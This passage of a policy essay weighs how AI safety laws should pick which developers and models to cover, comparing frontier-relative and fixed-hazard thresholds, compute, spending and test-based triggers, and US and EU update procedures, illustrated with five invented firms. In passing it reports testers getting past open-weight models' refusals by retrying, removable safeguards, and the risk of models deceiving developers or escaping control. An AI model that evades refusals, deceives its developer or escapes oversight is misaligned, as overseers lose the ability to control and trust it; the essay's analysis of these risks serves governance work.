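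A frontier-relative law also exempts firms that are behind, some of which are large. It exempts Firm D, which has $5 billion in revenue, but covers Firm B, which has few customers and the second-best model. Under either approach, a legislature can protect small companies by paying for their tests or simplifying their paperwork.

The Center for Data Innovation draws on both approaches. It proposes that Congress direct CAISI to write a definition based on "capabilities relevant to the risks these laws are intended to address", but it also wants the category to stay focused on a relatively small number of models. CAISI could do both while few models have those capabilities. Once many do, it would have to either regulate many models or leave out some that it knows to be dangerous.

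The remaining argument for following the leaders is that what they learn gives everyone else time to prepare. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed systems. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the same interval an "adaptation buffer". If a leader's tests show that its model can break into a type of industrial control system, a government can warn the operators before criminals can download a model that does the same. According to Toner, forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier or delaying their wide availability would lengthen the buffer.

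This is an excellent reason to make the leaders disclose what they find, but not a reason to exempt followers. Toner's suggestion of delaying wide availability would place some demands on followers, since the buffer usually ends when one of them publishes its weights.

### The case for covering every dangerous model

An attack that shuts down a hospital's network does the same harm whether the attacker used the newest model or last year's. Newsom made a version of this argument when he objected that SB 1047 ignored smaller models. Toner accepts the reasoning, although she opposes long-term restrictions on access to models. She writes that the ability to help a novice hack a power grid or engineer smallpox is a fixed level of capability, so a policy that restricts only the most advanced systems will not contain it. She credits Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang with an unusually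 clear plan for containing such capabilities by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights against theft and building safeguards into models.

A follower's model can be more dangerous than a leader's equally capable one. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro refused some tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works), but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban customers and improve its safeguards when someone finds a weakness, but a developer that has published its model's weights can do none of this for the copies that other people run.

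These weaknesses come from publishing the weights more than from trailing the leaders. A leader that published its weights would lose the same controls, while Firm C keeps them as long as it offers its model only as an online service. In practice, publishing weights and trailing the leaders go together, because the strongest open-weight models come from followers.

A developer also cannot take back published weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats this as the reason decisions before release matter so much. Even limited sharing can be irreversible. Anderljung and colleagues recount that in 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model on request, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A law that applies to an open-weight model only after there is evidence of harm will therefore usually be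 too late.

The founding paper on frontier regulation also supports covering every model above a danger level. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models by whether they *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and used the state of the art to identify candidates. They expected the scope to change once regulators knew what dangerous systems looked like and could identify training runs likely to produce such capabilities "despite not achieving state-of-the-art performance".

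### Does last year's danger wear off?

A frontier-relative law stops covering a given level of capability once the leading developers have moved far enough past it. That would be harmless if society had adapted to that capability by then. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability without changing who has it. The paper classifies adaptive measures by where they interrupt the chain of events from model to harm.

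Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails meant to trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing a password. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff contact details private, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can defend itself by training employees to recognise such emails and by letting very few people open sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a successful theft, for example by storing misleading documents among the real ones. These measures all work whichever model wrote the emails.

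Societies do adapt to hazards, but adapting takes effort and can be slow. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not just because people became more careful. Society took decades to act on smoking after its harm was widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI may create new problems faster than institutions can respond to the old ones.

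A compute threshold that tracks capability has to fall as fast as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler call that rate an upper limit on how fast a threshold that tracks *risk* needs to fall. If defences improve, the threshold could fall more slowly, stay the same or even rise. But it would have to fall faster than the limit if conditions got worse, for example if attackers became more numerous or AI turned out to help attack more than defence. Heim and Koessler think a threshold below the frontier could be justified if society fails to keep up.

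A simple calculation shows how much adaptation a frontier-relative law takes for granted. Let m be the law's margin and v the number of points by which the best model's score rises each year. A given level leaves the frontier band m/v years after the leaders first reach it. If society needs D years to make that level harmless, then for

D − m/v years

models at that level are still dangerous but no longer covered.

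On Epoch AI's capabilities index, v, the frontier's rate of progress, has recently been about 14 points a year. With a margin of five points, the law would stop covering a given level after about four months. If society needed two years to adapt to that level, coverage would end about 20 months too soon. AISI found that recent open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in hacking. If hacking ability rises in step with the general index, the first open-weight model to reach a given level would arrive about when the law stopped covering that level, or up to three months later.

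The legislature could close the gap by choosing a wider margin. Allowing two years for adaptation would require a margin of 28 points. The best score in April 2026 was 159.4, so the law would cover models scoring as low as 131.4, well below a level that at least eight developers had already passed. With a margin that wide, a frontier-relative law would cover much the same models as a fixed-hazard law for as long as the danger lasted.

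Nobody has measured D, and it must differ between dangers. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but its customers may take much longer to install the fix. The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 suggests that many organisations had not fully used their preparation time, even though defenders were finding and repairing flaws with the same kinds of models. For biology, Toner's examples of useful preparation include vaccines against whole families of viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and better outbreak detection. These physical programmes could easily take years.

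*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a more pessimistic answer. Adaptation could replace control only if defences worked in every relevant field, which the paper calls "a very strong requirement". Some technologies may be much easier to use as weapons than to defend against, and threats of punishment do not deter a suicidal terrorist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested". Toner also limits her own argument. She would not "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrived within a few years, and she does not extend the argument to models that escape human control, because people have no comparable experience of adapting to that.

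The one real link between the leaders' progress and everyone else's safety is that defenders can use the newest models against attackers who have only older ones. Anderljung and colleagues and Bernardi and colleagues both recommend this, and Toner thinks it can work "to some extent in some cases". But even when Firm A has a better model in its data centre, someone still has to pay for and carry out the work of updating a hospital's software.

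Evidence that defences work is a good reason to raise the danger level H for a particular harm. A frontier-relative law in effect raises H whenever the leaders advance, even if there is no such evidence.

### Does one more dangerous model make a difference?

Suppose Firm E has published the weights of a model that scores 88, so anyone can download it. Firm C then launches a service whose model scores 84. C could argue that regulating its service is pointless, because a criminal can use E's model instead.

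This argument concerns marginal risk, the amount by which a model increases danger compared with some baseline. The general idea is sound. Anderljung and colleagues would call a capability dangerous only if access to it significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could do without the model. A model that repeats instructions from a public library adds little risk.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, shows how the argument works when the baseline is other models. It scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models did about as well. On that result alone, gpt-oss gave people little that they could not already download. But the best models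 were also within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so all of them might add a good deal to what people could do without such models.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six companies considered competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly, in their safety policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a model with a dangerous capability and weaker protection. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

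For misuse, the reasoning holds only under conditions that Williams and colleagues consider doubtful. Criminals would have to know about the less protected model and be able to switch to it easily, but someone who already uses C's service may not know what E's model can do, or may lack the hardware or skill to run it. Criminals would also have to gain nothing from using two models together, which Williams and colleagues think unlikely because one may be better at planning an attack and another at writing the code.

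The reasoning is even weaker for other kinds of harm. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, a second model with the same fault harms additional people. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give an example in which each risky model has a 1% chance of causing an incident. Two such models roughly double the chance, and ten raise it to almost 10% if the chances are independent, not counting any danger from the models interacting.

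Even accurate comparisons can lower standards across the industry. If each company may match the least careful one, a single company that drops its safeguards allows all the others to do the same. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer, but that guarantees little if the other developer has released an open-weight model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

Standards can also fall gradually. Suppose ten companies, one after another, each add 5% to the total risk because they consider an increase that small unimportant. After the tenth, the total is 63% higher, even though every company applied its own rule correctly.

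Meta's policy showed a further problem by treating a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies each had a model sufficient for an attack, neither model would be essential, so on a literal reading neither would meet the threshold. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to a defence available to mine owners when a worker has been exposed to asbestos in five mines and exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts hold every owner liable.

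At least one of these policies has changed. Anthropic (2026) published a new version in February, which commits the company to reporting on both overall and marginal risk every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Reporting overall risk helps because comparisons between companies can hide a rising total. But comparisons remain in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version that took effect in July has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

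The companies' reasoning supports a common legal minimum. Google DeepMind observed in its policy that some protections help society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. No company can make the others do so, but a law can within its jurisdiction. A frontier-relative law would bind only the leaders, and it would exempt followers because of their rank, even if no one had shown that their models add no risk.

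One part of the marginal-risk argument is sound. If equivalent weights are already public, requiring C to guard its own weights against theft achieves little, because a thief could get the equivalent for free. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice appears to accept this comparison for security measures, but it is less clear whether it does so for other safeguards. A regulator could reasonably relax the security requirement after checking both models. The regulator should not leave that decision to C, which has an interest in the answer and usually cannot see how well its competitors' safeguards work.

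### How many developers can a law reach?

Bernardi and colleagues doubt that a law based on an absolute level of capability can last. As training gets cheaper, such a law would apply to ever smaller organisations and perhaps eventually to individual citizens, which they consider "both impractical and undesirable". They write that rules based on relative performance "may remain more feasible", though society would still need to adapt to everything those rules leave out.

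Toner uses uranium to illustrate the problem. Governments can control nuclear weapons partly because a bomb takes a large amount of highly enriched material. If the required amount and enrichment kept falling, inspectors would first watch enrichment plants, then small workshops and finally anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Each year the controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

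*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) presents the same idea as an economic model. Each person or group compares what a capability is worth to them with what it costs to get. As the cost falls, more of them find the capability worth getting, until supervising them all may take more effort than the government can sustain. Export controls and similar measures raise the cost and so delay that point. Sytsma adds that enforcement lasts longer if its cost grows slowly as the number of people to monitor rises. The model is deliberately simplified and doesn't predict when control will fail.

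For lesser harms, that point may already have passed. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, voice-cloning fraud, targeted scam emails and fake images, using past cases to set the scale of each campaign. Ten older Nvidia chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be more than enough for any of these campaigns.

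Puri also measured ordinary uses such as transcribing customer calls, predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems. Each needed more computing power than the harmful campaigns did, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a great deal of legitimate work. His results concern the computing power needed to run small models, and he acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size can carry out all the campaigns. The harms he studied are also far below the mass casualties that frontier laws address. The results show what happens to a fixed-hazard law when its danger level is low or was set long ago.

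The number of developers is not yet the main obstacle to regulating every model that poses the severe dangers leading models have begun to pose. About a year after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, at least seven developers had passed its level. A government can readily supervise seven firms, and the European Commission reportedly sent its first requests for information to more than 30 providers. But the number will grow as training costs fall. At the conventional rate of progress, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost $1 million in about three years.

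Jurisdiction is a more immediate problem. Two of the seven developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, are Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. California and the EU can set conditions for selling a model in their markets and fine companies that do business there, but they can't easily stop people from downloading weights from a server abroad or recall copies that people already have.

After such a release, a fixed-hazard law could still require companies that sell access to the published model to monitor its use, which would hinder criminals who lack the skill or hardware to run it themselves. The law could not stop a well-organised group with its own computers. For that threat, Sytsma recommends concentrating on the scarce inputs needed to turn an AI model's help into harm. Someone who wants to make a virus, for instance, may need to order synthetic DNA, and suppliers can screen orders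 whether or not the customer used AI.

Moving protection away from developers also has drawbacks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules on how people use AI can be as burdensome as rules on models, often more so, and can discourage businesses from adopting the technology. Screening DNA orders is narrower because it puts the duty on suppliers of one dangerous input and places none on most AI users.

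A fixed-hazard law can work against a particular danger only until the capability spreads beyond the regulator's reach, but this limit doesn't justify exempting followers from the start. In the early months, few developers have the capability and defenders most need time, so a duty that delays an unsafe release by half a year is useful even if the capability eventually spreads. Once equivalent weights are widely available and there are too many developers to supervise, the regulator should drop the duties that no longer help and put its effort into defences.

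### Matching each duty to a target

The arguments that hold up on each side support different duties. New dangers tend to appear first in the leaders' models, which is a reason to make the leaders search for them and report what they find. A known danger persists in followers' models until defences against it are adequate, which is a reason to require safeguards from every developer with a model above the danger level. The table applies this division to the five invented firms, with the frontier band starting at 90 and the danger level at 80.

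| Duty | Purpose | Models that should have it | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report planned training runs and newly discovered abilities | give governments and defenders early warning | those at or near the frontier | A, B |
| Search for dangers that nobody has yet defined | find the next danger level | those at or near the frontier | A, B |
| Take a standard test for a known danger | find out which models are above the level | any that might be above it | A, B, C, D, E |
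| Adopt safeguards, such as monitoring, identity checks or a delay in publishing weights | prevent a known harm | those above the level | A, B, C, E |
| Report serious incidents | find out which safeguards fail | those above the level | A, B, C, E |

D takes a standard test because a score of 75 is too close to 80 for anyone to be sure in advance. Once it shows that its model is below the level, it has no further duties. E must take its test before publishing the weights, since it cannot add safeguards to other people's copies afterwards.

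Anderljung and colleagues proposed safeguards that depend on a model's assessed risk, not on how it ranks against other models. A model with no severe risk needs no extra restrictions. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer spends perhaps a year limiting who can obtain the weights and watching for new evidence. A model with some dangerous uses needs strong protections, such as checks on customers' identities. A developer that cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence should not release the model.

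Existing laws don't consistently match duties to targets. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, which suits its stated aim of tracking the frontier. ARI points out that the law doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model people are already using. The EU's Code of Practice ties safeguards to what each model can do, but only for models in a category based on rank, so E could lose its duty to guard against a danger that has not changed.

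California could create the same mismatch if it adds the mandatory safety standards it announced in November 2026 and keeps SB 53's definitions. A definition meant to select companies that should report on new capabilities would then also determine which companies must guard against older ones. If each duty had its own definition, Firm A's release of a model that scores 106 would end B's duty to search for unforeseen dangers, because B would no longer be near the frontier. B would still have to keep its safeguards, because its model would be as dangerous as before.

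## How can a law keep tracking the target it chose?

Once a legislature has chosen which developers to regulate, it needs a trigger that will still cover them as chips, algorithms and companies change. Drafters have proposed counting training operations, testing models for dangerous abilities, measuring what companies spend, and combining these. Some of the designs below use spending, so suppose that Firm A spends $15 billion a year on AI research and development, B $1.5 billion, D $1.2 billion, E $150 million and C $20 million.

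### A compute line tied to the largest training run

To track a frontier-relative target, a law can cover every model trained with at least a set fraction, such as one tenth, of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Under the forecasts described earlier, this rule would cover a roughly steady number of new models each year.

The formula depends on a number that the leading companies keep secret. Epoch AI's largest estimate is about 5 × 10^26 operations, while the LessWrong estimate for a leading model of 2026 is 1.3 × 10^27. A threshold set at one tenth of that number would be 5 × 10^25 operations under the first estimate and 1.3 × 10^26 under the second, so a developer planning a run of 10^26 operations could not tell whether the law would apply.

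The regulator could require the leaders to report the size of their runs confidentially, but if the published threshold were exactly a tenth of the largest run, anyone could work out that run's size. Rounding the threshold to values such as 10^26, 3 × 10^26 and 10^27, and changing it only on 1 January, would reveal little to competitors and let developers plan a year ahead. The regulator would still have to audit the reports, because a leader that understated its own run could lower the threshold and so impose duties on smaller rivals, even though it would remain covered by the law itself.

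Auditors would also need rules for what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list as open questions whether the total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, whether repeated work counts twice when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, and whether all later computation counts as training if a model keeps learning after release. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, so that one covered a model and the other did not. Companies would also have a reason to choose a counting method that kept them just below the threshold.

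Even a perfect count could miss a flagship like GPT-5, which used less training compute than its predecessor.

### A compute line that falls as algorithms improve

To keep tracking a fixed danger with the same measurement, the regulator would have to estimate the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and lower the threshold to match. Ho's 80% range for that gain is 2- to 50-fold. After two years, a threshold that began at 10^26 operations should be 2.5 × 10^25 if the yearly gain is 2-fold, or 4 × 10^22 if it is 50-fold. The lower threshold would be below the level at which the EU begins to treat a model as general-purpose.

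The regulator could avoid the estimate by setting the line at the least compute used by any model known to be dangerous. If that model were E's, the line would be at 2 × 10^25 and would cover A, B, D and E. But once officials tested C's distilled model and found it dangerous, that one model would lower the line to 3 × 10^24 for the whole industry. The line would then cover all five firms, along with every harmless model that used at least that much compute.

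Companies can also get more from a small model than its training compute suggests. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, which SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered, although it could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. They also ask why a system of dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel should be safer than one large model merely because each one took less compute to train.

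American export controls in the 1990s show how hard it is to maintain a technical threshold. They defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed that limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to the Institute for Law & AI. Raising the limit relieved companies of a burden, but each reduction in an AI threshold would impose duties on companies that previously had none, and they could be expected to resist.

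### Tests for specified dangerous capabilities

A law can instead cover any model that passes a defined test, such as completing an attack on a simulated network. The test tracks a fixed-hazard target directly and is the only single measurement discussed here that covers Firm C. The developer, a private evaluator or a government laboratory could run it. A broad capability index like the one prepared for the Joint Research Centre could screen out weak models cheaply, but it does not measure any particular danger.

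A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. If a model can complete the simulated attack one time in ten, it has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row (0.9^10) and a 4% chance of failing 30. A criminal can keep trying. The result also depends on how long the model may compute before it answers and which tools it has, so the law or a regulation must specify both. Otherwise a developer could choose the conditions under which its model does worst.

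This design can govern a model's release but hardly its development, because a firm result comes only after training. That may be too late for dangers such as a model deceiving its developer, which Ball and Ramakrishnan expect to emerge during training, when they will be hardest to detect.

They also argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look. This is a serious objection to making the test result the only trigger, but the law could instead require testing based on something simpler, such as a low compute threshold or a score on an inexpensive general test. It could then treat an untested model as dangerous until its developer shows otherwise, so a company would gain nothing by not looking. Remedies like this don't help with dangers that nobody has thought of, because a regulator cannot write a test for them.

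### Triggers based on the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan would define a law's coverage by company rather than by model. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

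Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier companies and their budgets change much more slowly than models do, and that officials without technical training can follow those changes more easily. American law often regulates banks and insurers at the level of the company. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, since a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail.

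Some of the risks they describe do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also have a skilled autonomous agent that knows nothing secret about biology, and a weaker model that does. Either might be fairly safe alone, but together they could be dangerous. A law that covers the company can also require A to assess its small distilled models, which SB 53 lets it leave out of its safety framework.

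The trigger tracks the leading developers through the resources they need to lead. It works well for B, because the clause counts spending and so can cover a developer before it has revenue. It also covers D, which spends heavily with poor results, but it misses C and E. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a role for other kinds of regulation, but they are mainly concerned with new risks at the frontier, where the state needs to gather evidence. Their proposal addresses that problem well but does not address the spread of known dangers.

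The threshold would also need updating more often than they suggest. In July 2025, they proposed setting it at $1 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about that much on compute every nine days. If leading firms' spending grew 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates the cost of training their models does, the threshold would have to rise to about $12 billion after two years to stay in the same position relative to them.

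Companies could try to stay below a spending threshold by relabelling research as product costs, dividing it among subsidiaries or having a partner pay for the computing. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill with a spending test, counts development costs however a company treats them in its accounts. It also counts affiliates, as SB 53's revenue test does, but defines them as entities linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that could leave out a subsidiary that a company owns directly. The drafters could close this gap by adding direct control to the definition.

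### Different triggers for different duties

The division of duties proposed in the previous section needs at least two triggers. The law could base the duty to disclose new abilities and search for unknown dangers on a company's research spending, then exempt any company whose best model is well behind the leader's. It could base the duty to have safeguards on tests for specified dangers, using an inexpensive screen to decide which models must take them.

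The Institute for Law & AI describes another way to define the upper tier, based on what regulators don't yet know. The Toxic Substances Control Act restricts the manufacture of any "new chemical substance", meaning one that isn't on a list maintained by the Environmental Protection Agency. An AI law could likewise cover models whose abilities officials don't yet understand, and stop covering them once officials do. This fits the reason for watching the leaders more closely than a compute threshold does. D's model would probably leave the upper tier quickly, because officials would already have seen older models do everything it can. But the institute expects that a regulator would need either a proxy or a formal process to decide when a model had become familiar.

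The tiers would work in sequence. A leader's search reveals a new danger, officials write a test for it, and every developer whose model might pass must take that test. The weak point is small developers such as C, which would need to know about the duty and which officials would need to find. Officials could get some help from companies that rent out computing power and from leaders that notice large-scale copying of their models' answers. A foreign developer could still publish its model's weights without taking any test.

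The table applies the five designs. The first threshold is one tenth of A's training run. The falling threshold started at 10^26 operations two years ago and has fallen by a factor of three each year, to 1.1 × 10^25. The upper tier in the last column consists of companies that spend over $1 billion a year and have a model within ten points of the leader's.

| Firm | Capability | One tenth of the largest run | Falling compute line | Danger tests | Research spending above $1 billion | Two triggers |
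|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | covered | covered | covered | covered | disclosure and safeguards |
| B | 95 | covered | covered | covered | covered | disclosure and safeguards |
| C | 84 | – | – | covered | – | safeguards |
| D | 75 | covered | covered | tested, then released | covered | tested, then released |
| E | 88 | – | covered | covered | – | safeguards |

Raising the threshold from one tenth to one quarter of the largest run would leave only A and B above it, but this correction works because of the numbers invented for these firms. In practice, a regulator would have to measure capability before it could choose the right fraction, and it would then have little need for a compute threshold.

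### Who may change the trigger

Every design includes some number that will go out of date. The simplest way to update it is for the legislature to amend the law. The Institute for Law & AI explains that passing a statute takes more time and political effort than issuing a regulation, but opponents have fewer ways to challenge it in court. Under the final version of SB 1047, an agency could have changed the compute thresholds starting in 2027, but only a new law could have changed the $100 million cost condition.

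An annual advisory report, as in SB 53, gives legislators a recommendation to consider each year. The legislature still makes any change, so a new number has the legal force of a statute, but the number stays the same if legislators ignore the report. Arnold and Bernardo's comments on California's draft policy report, published by the Institute for Law & AI, recommend a clause stating the law's purpose, periodic reviews, and an updater with the necessary information and expertise. The purpose clause matters most here because the updater can use it to decide whether to raise or lower the number.

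Agency rulemaking can be faster than legislation, but in the United States it is still slow compared with AI development. A federal agency normally has to publish its proposal, take public comments, respond to them, and wait at least 30 to 60 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. The Institute for Law & AI puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. Review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs typically adds several months for economically significant rules.

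Suppose the process takes a year and the new number takes effect six months later. If the leaders' largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, a frontier-relative threshold that was right when the agency proposed it will be too low by a factor of almost ten when it takes effect. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a fixed-hazard threshold will be about five times too high by then. An agency could avoid most of this error by publishing a multi-year schedule or a formula in a single rule.

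Congress can also shorten the process by setting a deadline, limiting the comment period or exempting the updates from White House review. Agencies may skip some steps when they have "good cause". The Commerce Department's export-control bureau did this in October 2023, when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China.

The courts impose a different limit. Until 2024, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide the best interpretation themselves. The Institute for Law & AI illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that motors of up to three horsepower were "small". A trade association objected that motors between one and three horsepower were too powerful,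 but a court upheld the definition because it was a reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Today, a court would more likely choose the better of the two readings.

The word "frontier" could cause the same kind of dispute. Suppose a statute told an agency to regulate "frontier models" without defining them, and the agency set the threshold at one-fiftieth of the compute used in the largest training run because models of that size had become dangerous. A developer could argue that such a model was far below the frontier, and a judge might well agree. A legislature with a fixed-hazard target should therefore state the danger in the definition and expressly authorise the agency to lower the threshold. The institute warns that even this authority may not be enough if a breakthrough makes training compute the wrong thing to measure.

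A very broad authorisation risks being struck down under the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to an agency. Courts now require only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. But Justice Neil Gorsuch has proposed a stricter test, under which Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies to fill in details. The choice between a threshold that follows the leading developers and one tied to a fixed danger looks very much like a policy decision. The major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, also limits how much rulemaking power Congress can delegate. Opponents could invoke it if an agency used vague wording to bring hundreds of companies under a law.

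In the EU, the Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by delegated act. Article 97 gives the European Parliament and the member states' governments three months to object, which can be extended by another three. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold and add benchmarks, so it has more freedom than most American agencies would. It can also correct single cases by designating smaller models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this power with American bills' reliance on high compute thresholds combined with cost or revenue conditions. But the Act sets no deadline for revising the threshold, which still stood at 10^25 in early December 2026.

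Safeguards for newly discovered dangers need the fastest updates. If a leader discovers a new kind of attack, officials have four to seven months, based on AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag, to write a test and require followers to take it. An ordinary American rulemaking could easily take longer, so Congress would have to authorise a quicker procedure in advance.

### What the federal proposals would do

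Federal officials have acted before Congress. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Without published criteria, a company cannot know in advance what will stop a release, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government is targeting the leading developers or a level of danger.

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would have brought much of the state model into federal law, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state model, the draft would have applied even the lighter duties only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A new laboratory with the best model in the world but no customers would have had no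 duties under these provisions.

The draft relied on an advisory report for updates, in which the director of CAISI would have recommended each year from 2028 whether to change key definitions. The draft also offered CAISI the resources to do this well, with $300 million over three years and permission to pay technical experts more than normal government salaries, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

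In July, the sponsors moved the rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925. As the U.S. House of Representatives published it, the bill keeps the 10^26 threshold and sorts developers above it into three tiers:

| Tier | Condition, over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | none beyond training a frontier model | publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
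| Large frontier developer | revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | also publish a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | also have a licensed organisation assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

Firm A would be in the top tier, and B and D in the middle one. That is an improvement on SB 53, which puts heavier duties on D for a mediocre model than on B for an excellent one. C and E would have no duties, because both used less than 10^26 operations.

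Under section 3(f), an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but the bill doesn't give the official power to lower them. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years and determine "whether an increase is warranted". Any change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

The criterion for setting the thresholds, however, is close to a fixed-hazard target. The Under Secretary must choose the levels best calculated to include the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and exclude the rest. They must also consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which call for a lower threshold if the target is a fixed hazard.

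Suppose the Under Secretary applied this criterion to the five firms. D's model is below the danger level, so the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold to 2.5 × 10^26 and release D from coverage. C's and E's models are above the danger level, but the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover them. The bill describes a fixed-hazard target but grants a power that can produce only the frontier-relative result. The clause granting that power and the review clause both mention only increases. A lawyer might argue that the instruction to "set each threshold" at the right level implies a power to lower it, but after *Loper Bright* a court would owe no deference to the agency if it adopted that reading.

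The gap would also matter in an emergency. According to PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. E's model would not be a frontier model, so this power would not apply to it, however dangerous it proved. Also, only Congress could reverse an increase in the threshold, even if officials had raised it because of reassuring tests and later found a danger that the tests had missed.

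The restriction may be deliberate. Obernolte said the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If that is the aim, the sponsors should rewrite the criterion to match. If they intend the criterion as written, they could replace "increase" with "adjust" and let the official add a capability test. Lowering the compute threshold would then bring E only into the lightest tier, because E lacks the spending, and perhaps the resources, for the heavier duties.

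The bill makes it easier to update how officials and assessors examine a covered company than to update which companies are covered. An organisation that wants a licence to assess developers must explain how its methods will keep pace with technology, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if those methods become obsolete.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a different scope in its Advanced AI Framework, whose stated target is models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* turns this target into a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, combined with either $500 million in AI-related revenue or $1 billion in research spending. E meets the compute threshold but neither financial condition, while A, B and D meet the threshold and at least one of the conditions. The lower compute threshold therefore doesn't change which of the five firms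 are covered, and the financial conditions limit coverage to large developers even though the stated target is a fixed hazard.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said it represented the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These thresholds would stay fixed as the leading developers advanced, but they would determine when the government could intervene, not which developers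 have everyday duties.

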